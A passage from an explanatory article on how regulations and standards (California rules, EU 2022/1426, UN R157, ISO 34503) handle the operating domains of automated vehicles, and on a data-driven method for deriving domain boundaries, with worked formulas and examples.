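California's deployment rules, adopted in 2018, required manufacturers to certify that their vehicles were designed to be incapable of driving autonomously outside the disclosed domain. Taken literally, that allows no false acceptances. Waymo describes a less demanding design, in which the system is meant to be capable of reaching a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if the car encounters conditions outside its operating limits. That capability helps only if the system detects that the car has left those limits.

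The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles requires the manufacturer to set measurable limits for the driving system's domain. The system must recognize those limits, check that the conditions are met before it starts, respond when they no longer are, and anticipate leaving the domain. Anticipation matters because a car that reacts only after entering a lane closed for roadworks may already be among the workers.

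UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver remains available. An active system must detect every situation in which it has to hand control back to the driver. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, it must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does not respond.

The UN regulation also requires a data recorder, which stores events such as activation, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. If the system leaves its domain without detecting it and no incident follows, the exit may not trigger any of these events. The recorder can therefore show how the system responded to conditions it detected, but it was not designed to count undetected ones.

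ISO 34503, a 2023 standard, provides a common structure for describing a road vehicle's domain. It sorts conditions into scenery, environment and moving elements. It also includes temporary structures such as roadworks, so a developer who worked through it would have to consider construction zones explicitly. The standard does not set an accuracy requirement for recognizing the domain's boundary.

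None of these European, UN or ISO documents sets a numerical limit on the gate's false-acceptance rate. The EU regulation does suggest an overall target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, from which a manufacturer could derive one. Suppose a vehicle meets an outside condition once every 100 hours, and wrongly accepting it leads to a death once in 10,000 times. If this were the only source of risk, the gate could accept up to

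10⁻⁷ / (10⁻² × 10⁻⁴) = 10%

of those situations. If one wrong acceptance in 100 led to a death, the limit would be 0.1%. A single limit for all gates would therefore make little sense, but a regulator could require each applicant to derive a limit and show the assumptions behind it.

### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts usually write the list of operating conditions before development, and they may miss combinations that matter. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose building the domain from recorded operations instead. Each recorded condition inside the domain becomes an anchor xᵢ, such as an altitude and a speed. A new condition x has an affinity to each anchor,

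αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)),

where Σᵢ controls how far the anchor's influence reaches. The method combines these values into

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

and accepts x if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ.

For example, a gate might have a threshold of 0.5 and anchors at altitudes of 30 and 34 metres, each with a width of 2 metres. At 32 metres, the affinity to each anchor is 0.61 and the combined value is 0.85, so the gate accepts the input. At 38 metres, the combined value is 0.14, so the gate rejects the input.

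Recorded points from outside the domain can correct the boundary. If one of them has too high an affinity, the method shrinks the influence of the anchor that contributes most, and repeats this until every such point has an affinity below a limit that is lower than ζ. In the example, suppose 32 metres turned out to be outside and the limit was 0.4. Halving both widths would lower the combined affinity at 32 metres to 0.25, leaving a gap between the two anchors that a convex hull could not represent.

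Christensen and colleagues prove that this correction always ends. The order of the records does not affect the result, and repeated runs on the same data give the same boundary. They leave out neural out-of-distribution detectors because a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

If a regulator adopts the resulting formula as the certified domain, a gate can evaluate it exactly for the measured parameters, apart from rounding. False acceptances relative to the formula then come only from measurement error. Exact evaluation does not show that the regulator was right to adopt the formula. Christensen and colleagues set ζ by conformal calibration, which limits only false rejections. Their method is guaranteed to reject recorded points outside the domain, but not unrecorded ones.

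A domain derived from driving data cannot include a condition that nobody recorded. If a robotaxi's logs contain speed, weather and road type but not lane closures, the derived domain will omit lane closures too. More driving would cover more combinations of the recorded parameters but would not reveal the missing one. People still have to choose what to measure, and incident investigations are one way to find what they left out.

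The method also doesn't answer Ryan and McDermid's objection that the conditions people find meaningful may not be the ones that affect a network's performance. Its parameters are quantities such as altitude and speed, which predicted the network's errors much better in the drone flights than in the runway tests. Kaakai and colleagues partly address the objection by allowing brightness, contrast and blur as parameters for optical sensors.

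Engineers could also place the anchors among the network's internal features. The boundary might then follow the network's errors more closely, but a regulator could no longer read it as a set of altitudes or weather conditions. Retraining the network would change the features and require a new boundary, even if the approved flights stayed the same.
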